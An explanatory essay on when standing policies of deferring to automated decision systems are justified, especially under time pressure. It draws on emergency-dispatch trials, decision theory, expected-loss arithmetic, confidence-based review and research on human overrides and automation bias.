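# When Standing Policies of Deferring to Automated Decision Systems Are Justified Under Time Pressure

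## What is a standing policy of deferring to an automated system?

An automated decision system is software that recommends or makes decisions in individual cases. It can be as simple as a scoring formula or as broad as a general AI model. People who work with such software sometimes adopt a standing deference policy, which is a rule made in advance to act on the system's output in a certain class of cases instead of deciding each case afresh. These policies appeal most where decisions are urgent, as on emergency telephone lines.

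Suppose someone in Copenhagen rings the emergency number because a relative has collapsed. If the patient's heart has stopped, the dispatcher should send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once, and talk the caller through chest compressions. But the dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from the caller's words alone. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analysed these calls second by second and alerted the dispatcher on screen when the estimated probability of cardiac arrest passed a threshold. On average, dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, while the alert came after about 1.4 minutes.

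A dispatcher could ignore the alert and judge every call on what the caller reports, or weigh the alert with the other evidence. A stricter approach is to send the full team on every alert unless a specified sign of error turns up, such as a caller reporting that the patient is sitting up and talking. The strictest is to send the team on every alert, whatever the caller reports. Only the last two approaches are standing policies of deference. A dispatcher who weighs the alert may agree with it every time and still have no policy of deferring, because each agreement is a fresh decision.

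The Copenhagen trial compared unaided judgment with weighing. On a random half of the flagged calls the software displayed its alert, which dispatchers were free to ignore; on the other half it kept the alert hidden. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the confirmed arrests with the alert on display and 90.5% without it, a gap that chance could explain, and they were no faster. Blomberg and colleagues then worked out what obeying every displayed alert would have done. Dispatchers would have caught 22 more arrests and recognised the others about 20 seconds sooner. They would also have acted on 2,122 false alarms out of 2,581 alerts. (The trial analysed only arrests that the software had flagged, so within that group perfect obedience catches everything by construction. Across all the calls it processed, the software missed 15% of arrests. Whoever writes a deference policy had better specify whether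 it covers the system's silences as well as its alerts.)

Such tools are spreading much faster than the evidence for them. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published since January 2021 and found 18. Two were randomised trials, which together showed no consistent improvement. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. Constantin (2026), in *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*, reported that the city's fire department had done this since December 2023 without disclosing it to the public. The software prompts dispatchers to route some callers to a nurse line. By September 2026 the city council was scrutinising it, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026), and one councilmember wanted humans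 to "remain in the loop, end to end". That demand doesn't settle whether dispatchers should defer to the software, because a dispatcher who obeys every prompt is still in the loop.

### Deciding how to decide

Somebody has to choose among these four approaches, preferably before a call comes in. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called this kind of choice a second-order decision. In *Second-Order Decisions* (1999), they distinguished deciding a particular case from choosing a strategy for making such decisions or avoiding them.

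A later book chapter, also called *Second-Order Decisions*, lists eight strategies, four of which matter here. A rule, such as "no dogs in the restaurant", fixes results in advance, completely or almost completely. A presumption fixes them until someone rebuts it. Delegation hands the decision to somebody else, such as a doctor, a spouse or a government agency. Taking small steps means committing to little and leaving the larger question for later, as a couple does by living together before deciding about marriage. An emergency service would be taking a small step if it switched on alerts at one centre, for one condition, for three months.

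According to the chapter, a presumption differs from a rule with exceptions because it lets people proceed without the missing information. Compare the rule "send the full team on an alert, except when the patient is breathing normally" with the presumption "send the full team on an alert until someone shows that the patient is breathing normally". A dispatcher who knows how the patient is breathing will do the same thing under either. A dispatcher who doesn't know can't tell whether the rule or its exception applies, but under the presumption would send the team. This matters a good deal on an emergency line because some callers can't check the patient's breathing. In the Copenhagen trial, 25 of the 654 callers could not get to the patient at all.

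Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's test for choosing among the strategies is to keep the sum of decision costs and error costs as low as possible. Decision costs are the burdens of settling on an action, including time, effort and anxiety. Error costs are what people lose when the action turns out wrong, and they depend on the number, size and kind of mistakes. If deciding well were effortless, it would be best to judge each case on its merits, leaving aside the value of being able to plan ahead. Rules and delegations are useful because deciding well is burdensome and people make mistakes even when they try.

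The strategies also differ in when people do the thinking. Rules and most presumptions follow a High-Low pattern, with a lot of thought in advance and little on the spot. This suits organisations that face many similar decisions or whose staff change constantly. Coin-flipping and small steps are Low-Low because they take little thought at either stage, and people can also reverse small steps if they find they knew less than they thought. Delegation is typically Low-High, because the delegator does little thinking beforehand and leaves most of it to whoever makes the final decision.

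The word "sum" shouldn't be taken too literally, because according to the chapter these burdens have no simple common measure. A decision can take an hour, disrupt a night's sleep, or leave a lasting sense of guilt, and errors vary at least as much. In the Copenhagen figures, for example, the 22 missed arrests have to be weighed against 2,122 false alarms. The researchers estimated that obeying every alert in both halves of the trial would have raised the number of ambulances sent out with lights and sirens by 2.7%. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether other patients were waiting for those ambulances, and partly on a judgment about how much unnecessary alarm a life is worth, which the figures can't settle. People also sometimes want to answer for a decision themselves even when somebody else would make it better, which the chapter counts as another kind of burden.

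*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) classes the decision to act on an AI recommendation as delegation. That seems right for a single recommendation, but a standing policy adds a rule, such as "send the full team whenever the alert appears". The dispatcher follows this rule, while the software determines which calls the rule applies to. Anyone can read an ordinary rule, such as "send the full team whenever the caller reports that the patient is unconscious and not breathing normally", and work out what it requires on a given call. Hardly anyone can do the same for the alert rule when a machine-learning model produces the alert.

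This mixture of rule and delegation can fail because the rule is too crude or because the delegate is bad at the job. It also doesn't fit neatly into any of the three patterns. Choosing and testing the system should take a lot of work beforehand. After that the dispatcher does very little, and a machine does the work of a human delegate at almost no cost per call. An organisation that skips the testing has a policy that takes little effort at any stage, which puts it in the same group as deciding by coin flip.

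According to the chapter, knowing that the arrangement can end may be enough to keep a human delegate in line. That prospect has no effect on a scoring formula, so whoever adopted the policy has to monitor the formula.

### Rules of thumb and binding rules

A person can follow the same policy more or less strictly. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained this difference in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) and summarised it in an article, *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). Because rules generalise, they give the wrong result in some cases. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless forty-year-olds onto it.

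Someone who treats a rule as a rule of thumb follows it only when it serves its purpose, and does not see the rule itself as a reason to act. Someone who treats it as binding follows it even when it fails to serve that purpose, knowing that the result may be wrong by that standard. Schauer calls such a rule "entrenched". Whether a rule is entrenched depends on how people treat it, so the same instruction posted in a dispatch centre can be a rule of thumb for one dispatcher and binding for another.

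An intermediate position, which Schauer calls rule-sensitive particularism, is to decide each case on its merits but count the value of having a rule among those merits. A dispatcher who took this approach and felt sure that an alert was false would also consider what would happen to the policy if everyone who felt sure ignored it. Schauer regards all of these positions as points on a continuum, and the four ways of handling an alert are spread along it.

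A policy at the strict end is what *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* calls a "serious rule", which dictates what to do in every case within its terms. Joseph Raz's idea that some reasons exclude other reasons also belongs at this end. The article argues that rules work best when people believe they are serious in this sense, even though that belief is not quite true.

### What time pressure changes

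Time pressure takes two forms. In one, each further moment of deliberation makes the outcome worse, as when a patient goes without chest compressions while the dispatcher asks another question. In the other, deliberating does no harm until a deadline, after which it is useless, as when a bidder at an auction can keep thinking until the hammer falls. Either way, people who stop to collect information risk missing opportunities, as *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* observes of decisions generally. A heavy workload is a different problem. A clerk with ten thousand forms to process must put a lot of time and effort into decisions, but any single form can usually wait until tomorrow.

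A rule of thumb to follow the software unless it is plainly wrong only works if people have time to notice when it is wrong. A Copenhagen dispatcher who wanted to check an alert would have to ask the caller much the same questions as without one, and the alert's head start was only about 20 seconds. Checking would use up most or all of that time. A dispatcher who doesn't check follows the false alerts along with the true ones, so the rule of thumb becomes, in practice, a binding rule.

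The puzzle doesn't arise for every failure, because some are immediately obvious. A patient who takes the phone and starts talking, for example, is not in cardiac arrest. But other failures can be identified only afterwards. Blomberg and colleagues identified false alerts by matching the calls to a national registry of cardiac arrests, which a dispatcher can't do during a call.

So people who defer under time pressure are probably accepting something close to a binding rule, whether they mean to or not, and they need a justification that is good before the case arises. Moral philosophers have several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains why even people who judge acts purely by their consequences rarely recommend calculating those consequences on each occasion. People often lack detailed information, getting it can take more effort than the decision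 is worth, and they miscalculate, especially when they are biased or in a hurry. This reasoning concerns rules such as "don't break your promises", whose content anybody can read, and it is an open question how well it applies to a rule whose content is inside a piece of software.

People usually defend deferring to automated systems on three related grounds. The first is that acting on the output at once avoids the delay and effort of working the case out. The second is that a person who follows the system can't let prejudice, fear or self-interest influence the decision. The third is that the policy gives people something to act on when they don't know enough about the case to judge it themselves.

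## When does the time saved outweigh the system's errors?

Deferring to save time makes sense when the harm from the system's extra mistakes is smaller than the harm from waiting for a better answer. Anyone who can put rough numbers on both can compare them with one line of arithmetic:

expected loss = (chance of error × cost of an error) + (minutes of delay × cost per minute)

The expected loss is the average loss per case over many cases. It is Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's sum of error costs and decision costs, with delay as the only decision cost. For a person, delay and errors are connected, since someone who takes longer usually makes fewer mistakes. Software that answers at once causes no delay, so its expected loss depends only on its accuracy.

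Suppose a wrong decision causes 100 units of harm and each minute of delay causes 1. The system is right 94% of the time and answers at once. A person is right 85% of the time after 30 seconds and 97% of the time after five minutes.

| Policy | Loss from errors | Loss from delay | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to the system | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Snap judgment (30 seconds) | 15 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
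| Full review (five minutes) | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Deferring gives the best result, even though the careful reviewer makes half as many mistakes as the system. Full review prevents three mistakes in every hundred cases, which gains 3 units a case, but the delay it causes loses 5 units a case.

The case for deferring depends on the harm from delay, the system's accuracy, and the harm from a mistake. Full review prevents 3 units of harm from mistakes but takes five minutes, so it breaks even with deferring when each minute of delay does 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6, units of harm. If delay does less harm than that, a person should review every case. When each minute does 1 unit of harm, full review results in 8 units in total, so deferring is better only if the system is right more than 92% of the time. If a mistake does more than about 167 units of harm instead of 100, full review is better even than deferring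 to a system that is right 94% of the time.

Comparing the system with a person in a hurry sets a very low bar, even though hurry is the reason for wanting the system. The system need only be right 84.5% of the time to beat a snap judgment. An organisation that used this test could adopt a system that is right 85% of the time and lose 15 units a case, when full review would have lost 8.

Deferring to the system should be compared with the best thing people could feasibly do instead. Sometimes that is a snap judgment, because 30 seconds of thought beats five minutes once each minute of delay adds more than about 2.7 units of loss. Sometimes it is an option nobody has tried. If a person could be right 96% of the time after 90 seconds, the loss would be 5.5 units and deferring would no longer be best. To find out, somebody has to measure people's accuracy after different lengths of time, under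 the conditions in which they will work, since hurried people may behave differently with the system's answer in front of them.

Treating every error as equally bad is also a simplification. In the Copenhagen trial, obeying every displayed alert would have meant acting on about 96 false alarms for each extra cardiac arrest caught. Ignoring the time saved, this would have been worth it if missing an arrest is at least about 96 times as bad as sending the full team for nothing. The break-even ratio may be lower, because dispatchers may have sent the team to some of those false alarms anyway.

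### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

A person can review only the cases the system flags as doubtful. Suppose it flags 10% of cases and is right in 60% of those, while a reviewer who spends five minutes on each is right in 90%. Out of 1,000 cases, the system would get 40 of the 100 flagged cases wrong, and the reviewer would get 10 wrong. The system makes 60 mistakes per 1,000 cases overall, so the other 20 are among the 900 cases that nobody checks. With review, that leaves 30 mistakes, or an average loss of 3 units a case. The reviews add an average delay of half a minute a case, or 0.5 units. The total expected loss is 3.5 units a case, compared with 6 for deferring every time.

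Reviewing only the flagged cases leads to 30 mistakes, the same number as reviewing all 1,000 cases, with a tenth of the delay. A full review would produce 10 mistakes in the flagged cases and 20 in the rest. The system also makes 20 mistakes in the unflagged cases, so spending five minutes reviewing each of them would not reduce the total.

Reviewing only flagged cases works only if the flags track error. If the system flagged 100 cases at random, it would catch about 6 of its mistakes, and the reviewer would correct about half of those. The expected loss would be 6.2 units, slightly worse than with no review. With good flags, review can make sense even when time is very short. Reviewing a flagged case takes five minutes and prevents 30 units of loss on average, so it is worth doing until each minute spent adds 6 units of loss, ten times the break-even point for reviewing everything.

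The five-minute delay also applies only if a reviewer is free. One reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour, and a queue forms if flags arrive faster. A flagged case that waits 25 minutes for its five-minute review loses 30 units to delay, which cancels the review's entire expected gain. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads financial documents, therefore caps the share of cases sent to review, based on how many the reviewers can handle. It also counts the mistakes that remain after review. If no confidence threshold meets all the conditions, the system does not qualify to work alone, and the organisation may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents in companies, likewise evaluates the system and its reviewers together, then chooses the cheapest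 form of oversight that meets a reliability target.

### How well do flags track error?

The numbers in the example are plausible. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a small, fast program that imitates the choices of a "teacher" in a video game. If the program acted alone only when it gave its choice a probability of at least 90%, it would handle 90.8% of some 30,000 recorded situations. It agreed with the teacher in 98.4% of those, compared with 96.1% of all situations. In the remaining 9%, it agreed only about 73% of the time, so flagging those cases would have caught more than 60% of the disagreements. Agreement with the teacher doesn't guarantee that a choice is right, though, and it was measured on recorded situations instead of live play.

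In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had to flag 38% of cases for review, compared with 10% in the worked example. They had a small language model answer about 10,700 questions, nearly all of them about a short passage of text, and it got 81% right. They also trained a simple classifier to estimate from the model's internal state whether each answer was correct. When they set the threshold so that 95% of the accepted answers were correct, the classifier accepted 62% of the answers and left the rest for review. Of the answers left for review, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% overall. The flags therefore did track error, and the error rate in the review queue was about the same as in the worked example.

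A great deal depended on where the flag came from. When Alves and Vermeersch used the model's own stated confidence, no threshold reached even 90% accuracy, so there was nothing they could safely automate. Yet those stated confidences did well on a common test called calibration, which checks whether answers with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time. A system that gave every answer a score of 81% would pass that test perfectly and be useless for deciding which answers to review. Review needs scores that are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Anyone buying such a system should ask about that as well as about calibration. (The model had only two billion parameters, and larger ones may rate their own answers better.)

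Selective automation can also do better than either people or the system alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave students visual puzzles and the answers of an AI system that was right 60% of the time. Students who also saw the system's probabilities for each option scored only 60.5%. Their score would have risen to 69.5% if the system's answer had stood whenever its two highest probabilities were more than ten percentage points apart, and the student's answer had stood otherwise. The researchers calculated this afterwards from the answers of 20 students and did not test the policy in use.

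Even that policy corrected only 31% of the system's mistakes. Many of the others were confident mistakes, which a flag based on the system's confidence can't catch. In a separate study by Cohen and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 frequently gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on logic questions from a law school admission test. In the worked example, 20 of the 30 remaining mistakes are confident ones, and better reviewers wouldn't catch those 20 because no reviewer sees them.

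Raising the threshold catches more of these mistakes but uses up the time the policy was meant to save. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system for classifying defects on industrial surfaces, with a deliberately cautious threshold that sent 88% of cases to a person. At five minutes a review, that would come to 4.4 units a case in the worked example, nearly as much as reviewing everything. The system classified all 33 remaining cases correctly, but with so few cases, its true accuracy on such cases could be as low as 89%. The classifier made two mistakes in all 270 cases, both among its 14 least confident predictions, so in hindsight a much lower threshold would have caught both.

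For some kinds of case, there may be no good confidence threshold. *RadAnnotate* (2026), a study of software that labels radiology reports, found that filtering by confidence worked well for anatomy and for findings that the reports ruled out. No threshold gave acceptable results for findings that the reports described as uncertain. A deference policy for such a system could exclude that category.

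Thresholds also tend to work less well on new kinds of questions. When Alves and Vermeersch tried their classifier on six new sets of questions without changing the threshold, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%, so the share of confident mistakes more than doubled. Choosing a new threshold restored 95% accuracy, but the system then handled only 21% of the questions. They also had to know which of the new answers were right to choose it, and an organisation that checks only flagged cases won't have that information. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also check some of the confident answers, which is one way to detect a fall in accuracy.

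### When is more thought worth the wait?

Computer scientists worked out the general theory in the 1980s, for programs that had to decide how long to calculate before acting. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defined the expected value of computation, which in the simplest case is the expected improvement in the decision minus the expected loss from the delay. A program should calculate until this value is no longer positive, then act.

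In one example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has difficulty breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure. If doctors put her on a ventilator needlessly, she may face a long hospital stay and a high risk of diseases such as pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and they wait, her heart may stop. The ventilator is the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above a certain threshold. A program calculates upper and lower limits for that probability, halving the gap between them about every 36 seconds on the computers of the time.

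Suppose the ventilator is the better choice when the probability is above 30%, and the program has narrowed that probability to between 40% and 70%. Further calculation would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't change the decision, so the program should stop. Horvitz and colleagues found that, in their sample cases, the program could reach this point well before it finished calculating.

The value of more thought therefore depends on both the stakes and whether it could change the decision. Good flags are useful because they identify the cases where it could. In the worked example, five more minutes on a flagged case bring a gain of 30 units against a loss of 5, while the same time on an unflagged case brings the same loss and no gain. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) applies a similar idea to the board game Othello. Its program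 estimated which lines of play were worth exploring further. It soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions in the same way, while examining far fewer of them.

Working out whether to keep thinking also takes time. Horvitz and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested doing some of the analysis in advance. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, went further and argued that designers should look for the best program for a whole environment, given the machine it runs on, instead of the best deliberation in each case. Similar reasoning supports standing policies for people. A dispatcher can't do a cost-benefit analysis of every alert while the caller waits, but the emergency service can do one in advance for alerts in general.

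Russell and Subramanian also proved which program is best in some simple situations. When each minute reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from its running time, which is the comparison in the table above. When there is a known deadline and waiting does no harm before then, the best program is the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. Deferring is therefore better with a four-minute deadline, which is too short for full review. If the deadline is six minutes, full review is better, even though the system could have answered five minutes sooner.

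Often people know that a deadline is coming but not when. If something will signal its arrival, such as the next letter reaching a mail-sorting machine, a program can run several procedures in turn and act on its best answer when the signal comes. A person could do the same by noting the system's answer, starting a full review, and using the system's answer if time runs out. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten minutes. The review will be complete half the time, so the person will be right 95.5% of the time on average, compared with 94% for deferring at once. If nothing signals the deadline, the person can't tell when to stop reviewing and act, and Russell and Subramanian's results do not cover that case.

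Psychologists have since applied the theory to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental shortcut as the one with the highest expected value after subtracting the time and effort it takes, including what the person could have done with that time instead. They argue that simple rules will almost always beat elaborate calculation on this measure. But they also report that in experiments with simple visual judgments, such as which way most of a group of dots is moving, people gathered more evidence than would have maximized their rewards. If professional reviewers do the same, a five-minute review may take eight minutes. In the worked example, those three extra minutes would lose 3 units a case, as much as all the errors that remain after full review.

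### Who sets the deadline?

In a cardiac arrest, the patient's body determines how much harm a minute's delay does. In many other settings, people create the time pressure through decisions about staffing or targets, or through competition, as when AI developers race each other. Susser (2022) argues in *Decision Time* that people shouldn't assume faster decisions are better. The US Constitution guarantees defendants a speedy trial, partly because they may be in jail while they wait, but lawmaking is meant to be slow. A tool that helps lawyers sort through documents faster may therefore be welcome where a tool that speeds up legislation would not be. In the formula, the value of a minute saved can be zero or even negative.

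Waiting can also bring evidence that doesn't exist yet. Susser imagines a social media post that threatens to kill somebody. Later posts might reveal that the recipient is a friend who had lured the writer to a surprise party. More computing power wouldn't have helped a moderation system that judged the post the moment it appeared. The worked example assumed that the system is equally accurate whenever it answers, but here both the system and the person might do better by waiting.

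Fast decisions sometimes only move the work to a later stage. Social media companies automated much of their moderation, then had to set up slow appeals processes when users demanded a way to contest the mistakes. The formula can count the work of handling appeals as part of the cost of an error. Suppose every wrong decision in the worked example leads to an appeal, and staff time costs 1 unit a minute. If an appeal takes more than about 67 minutes, the full cost of an error passes 167 units, and reviewing every case would have been cheaper.

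Some deadlines exist only because an organisation has chosen to measure speed. Susser draws on the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's account of how Indiana automated welfare enrolment. The contract made call-centre response time a key performance measure, but not the accuracy of eligibility decisions. According to Eubanks, targets meant to speed up those decisions encouraged workers to close cases too early. A worker judged this way scores best by using the fastest procedure, even if it is no better than guessing. Applicants lose something by waiting, but they lose much more if the state wrongly turns them down.

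A slower process may be feasible even when an organisation acts as if it isn't. Susser cites a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report that Facebook gave politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra layers of human review before deciding whether to remove their posts. Other users got the faster process, which removed a significant number of posts that the company's own rules allowed. Facebook could evidently have reviewed those users' posts more carefully if it had been willing to pay more people to do it.

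Staff shortages are harder to classify. A dispatcher with six calls waiting can't hire anyone, so the harm from a minute's delay is as real as in a natural emergency, but the official who writes the policy may be able to hire. Suppose each minute of delay in the worked example loses 1 unit only because other cases are waiting, and more staff would reduce that to 0.3. Full review would then lose 4.5 units a case, while deferring would still lose 6. An organisation without useful flags should compare that saving of 1.5 units a case with the extra wages before treating the shortage as a reason to defer. An organisation with good flags has much less to gain from hiring, because its loss from reviewing flagged cases would fall only from 3.5 units to 3.15.

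## Does following the system reduce bias or add a new one?

The second common reason to defer is that following the system keeps human bias out of the decision. Unlike saving time, this reason applies equally well when there is plenty of time to think. It depends on the claim that people who override a good prediction, meaning they act against the system's output, usually make the result worse. Researchers have checked this claim by looking at how overrides turned out in hiring and in bail hearings. Others have studied the opposite mistake, in which people follow a system when they could have known it was wrong.

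### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic version of the argument in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counts, that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. In all but one, the formulas did about as well as the clinicians or better.

Those studies compared a person with a formula. An organisation considering a deference policy is instead choosing between the formula alone and a person who sees the formula's answer and can override it. In principle the person should do better, by following the formula most of the time and overriding it only when they have information it doesn't use. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should disregard the formula.

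A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override a formula. It is too rare for the formula to take into account, hard to mistake for anything else, and almost settles the question. Most reasons for overriding are much weaker. An applicant seems keen, or a defendant looks sullen, and nobody knows how much that matters. In 1989 Meehl and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, wrote in *Science* that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones.

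This mistake is easy to make with a good system. Suppose the system from the earlier worked example, which is right 94% of the time, handles 1,000 cases with two possible answers each. It makes 60 mistakes. A perceptive person might spot half of them, but also wrongly see an exception in 5% of the other 940 cases. Their overrides would correct 30 mistakes and add 47, for a total of 77. With a system that is right only 80% of the time, the same person would correct 100 mistakes and add 40, reducing the total from 200 to 140. So a person with real insight can improve on a mediocre system but do worse than a good one. To improve on the better system, this person would have to see false exceptions in fewer than about 3.2% of the cases it gets right.

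People also have little chance to learn that they are doing this. A manager who turns down a recommended applicant never finds out how well that applicant would have done.

### Hiring managers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training, so the firms badly wanted people who would stay. The firms introduced an online test that scored each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the scores but could hire whomever they liked. Even so, workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer.

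With the test in place, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one did. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly ten percentage points), the people that manager hired stayed 6–7% less time, or about a week for the median worker. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

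Hoffman and colleagues also checked whether those managers just had unusually weak green applicants to choose from. They looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. They also stayed 4% longer than yellow applicants hired ahead of them, though chance could explain that gap. Managers who made many exceptions also didn't seem to be giving up longer service for faster workers. Among the quarter of workers whose hourly output was on record, the ones they hired were no more productive than the rest.

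The firms didn't record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where green applicants turned the job down. More importantly, the study compared managers who made exceptions at different rates, and no firm banned exceptions entirely. A few exceptions may therefore be better than none, even if managers who make many do worse than managers who make few. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' judgment may be more valuable in hiring for skilled jobs.

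### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) comes closer to estimating what a ban on overrides would do. It studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. By law the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. A scoring formula estimates that risk and recommends release or detention. Between 2016 and 2020 the judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

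It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes. When a judge jails a defendant the system recommended releasing, nobody can see whether the defendant would have missed a court date. Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to its 62 judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their defendants' behaviour indicates how similar defendants would have behaved if stricter judges had released them.

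They then compared each judge with the formula at that judge's own release rate. A judge who releases 90% of defendants will see more missed court dates than one who releases 70%, but the higher release rate reflects a view about how much risk the public should bear. Comparing that judge with a formula that also releases 90% shows which is better at choosing whom to release.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the formula would have, and nearly 70% could have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

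The other 10% of judges beat the formula, and their decisions were also fairer. They overrode it no less often than their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper. Their political affiliations and years of experience were similar too, and the only notable difference in background was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the judges who beat the formula put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, none of which the formula used, while the other judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

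The unsuccessful judges also saw grounds for an exception where there were none. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they became much more likely to detain other people with low risk scores, even though nothing about those people had changed. This had no detectable effect on misconduct.

Public pressure changes how often judges override algorithmic recommendations but doesn't seem to make them better at it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

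Some people override a system because they have lost faith in it altogether, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes how people who have seen a system make a mistake tend to discount or avoid its advice, even when it demonstrably outperforms them. Every system makes mistakes, so an organisation that leaves overrides to personal confidence can expect more bad overrides after each conspicuous failure.

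### Following a system that is wrong

A ban on overrides would also stop people from correcting the system when they have good evidence against it. Many people fail to correct it even without a ban. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking available evidence that contradicts it.

In the best-known demonstration, a 1992 simulator study described by Jovchevski and colleagues, professional pilots had to deal with an engine fire. An automated checklist advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of that group did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Only 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The study tested one scenario with the technology of its day, so the figures don't show how often people follow modern systems into error.

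Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of the bias. In the weak form, people don't look at contrary evidence, while in the strong form they see it and follow the system anyway. During the 2003 Iraq war, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system acted on its threat classifications even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. The missiles hit a British and an American aircraft and killed three people.

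A strict deference policy makes the strong form compulsory. A dispatcher who must send the full team on every alert has to send it even when the patient can be heard chatting in the background. Whoever writes such a policy accepts these errors in advance, in return for getting rid of harmful overrides. (Jovchevski and colleagues also object on moral grounds, since such deference interferes with people's duty to use their own judgment.)

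Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how often people make these errors when they are free to disagree with the system. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led the experts to abandon an answer they had got right on their own. Earlier studies in other medical specialties had found rates of 6–11%. But the experts did better overall with the system than without it, so its advice must have reduced error more than it added to it.

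### What haste adds

If people follow bad advice more often when they are in a hurry, the bias is worst where deference policies are most tempting. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 316 people recruited online. Participants picked medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. Half the participants worked with a clock and a suggested time of 60 seconds per puzzle. The AI system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20%, and a wrong one 20%.

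| Help from the AI system | Clock? | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice shown at the start | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice shown at the start | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

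In this experiment, time pressure made people who saw the advice at the start much more likely to follow it when it was wrong or second-best. Yet their average score hardly fell under time pressure, while people without advice lost 15 points out of 100.

The system alone would have scored 0.70. Hurried people who saw its advice at the start scored 0.74, so strict deference would have lowered their score by 0.04 and saved 41 seconds a puzzle. If a wrong answer does 100 units of harm, as in the earlier worked example, deferring is better only when a minute's delay does more than about 5.9 units of harm. The puzzles showed participants every relevant fact, which must have made errors easier to catch than they would be on a telephone line.

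Participants also differed in a way the averages don't show. The half who were less inclined to follow flawed advice did better than both the system and unaided people, even under time pressure, while the other half did no better than the system alone. People's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which group they would be in for the next ten, so an employer might be able to identify the better group in a trial period.

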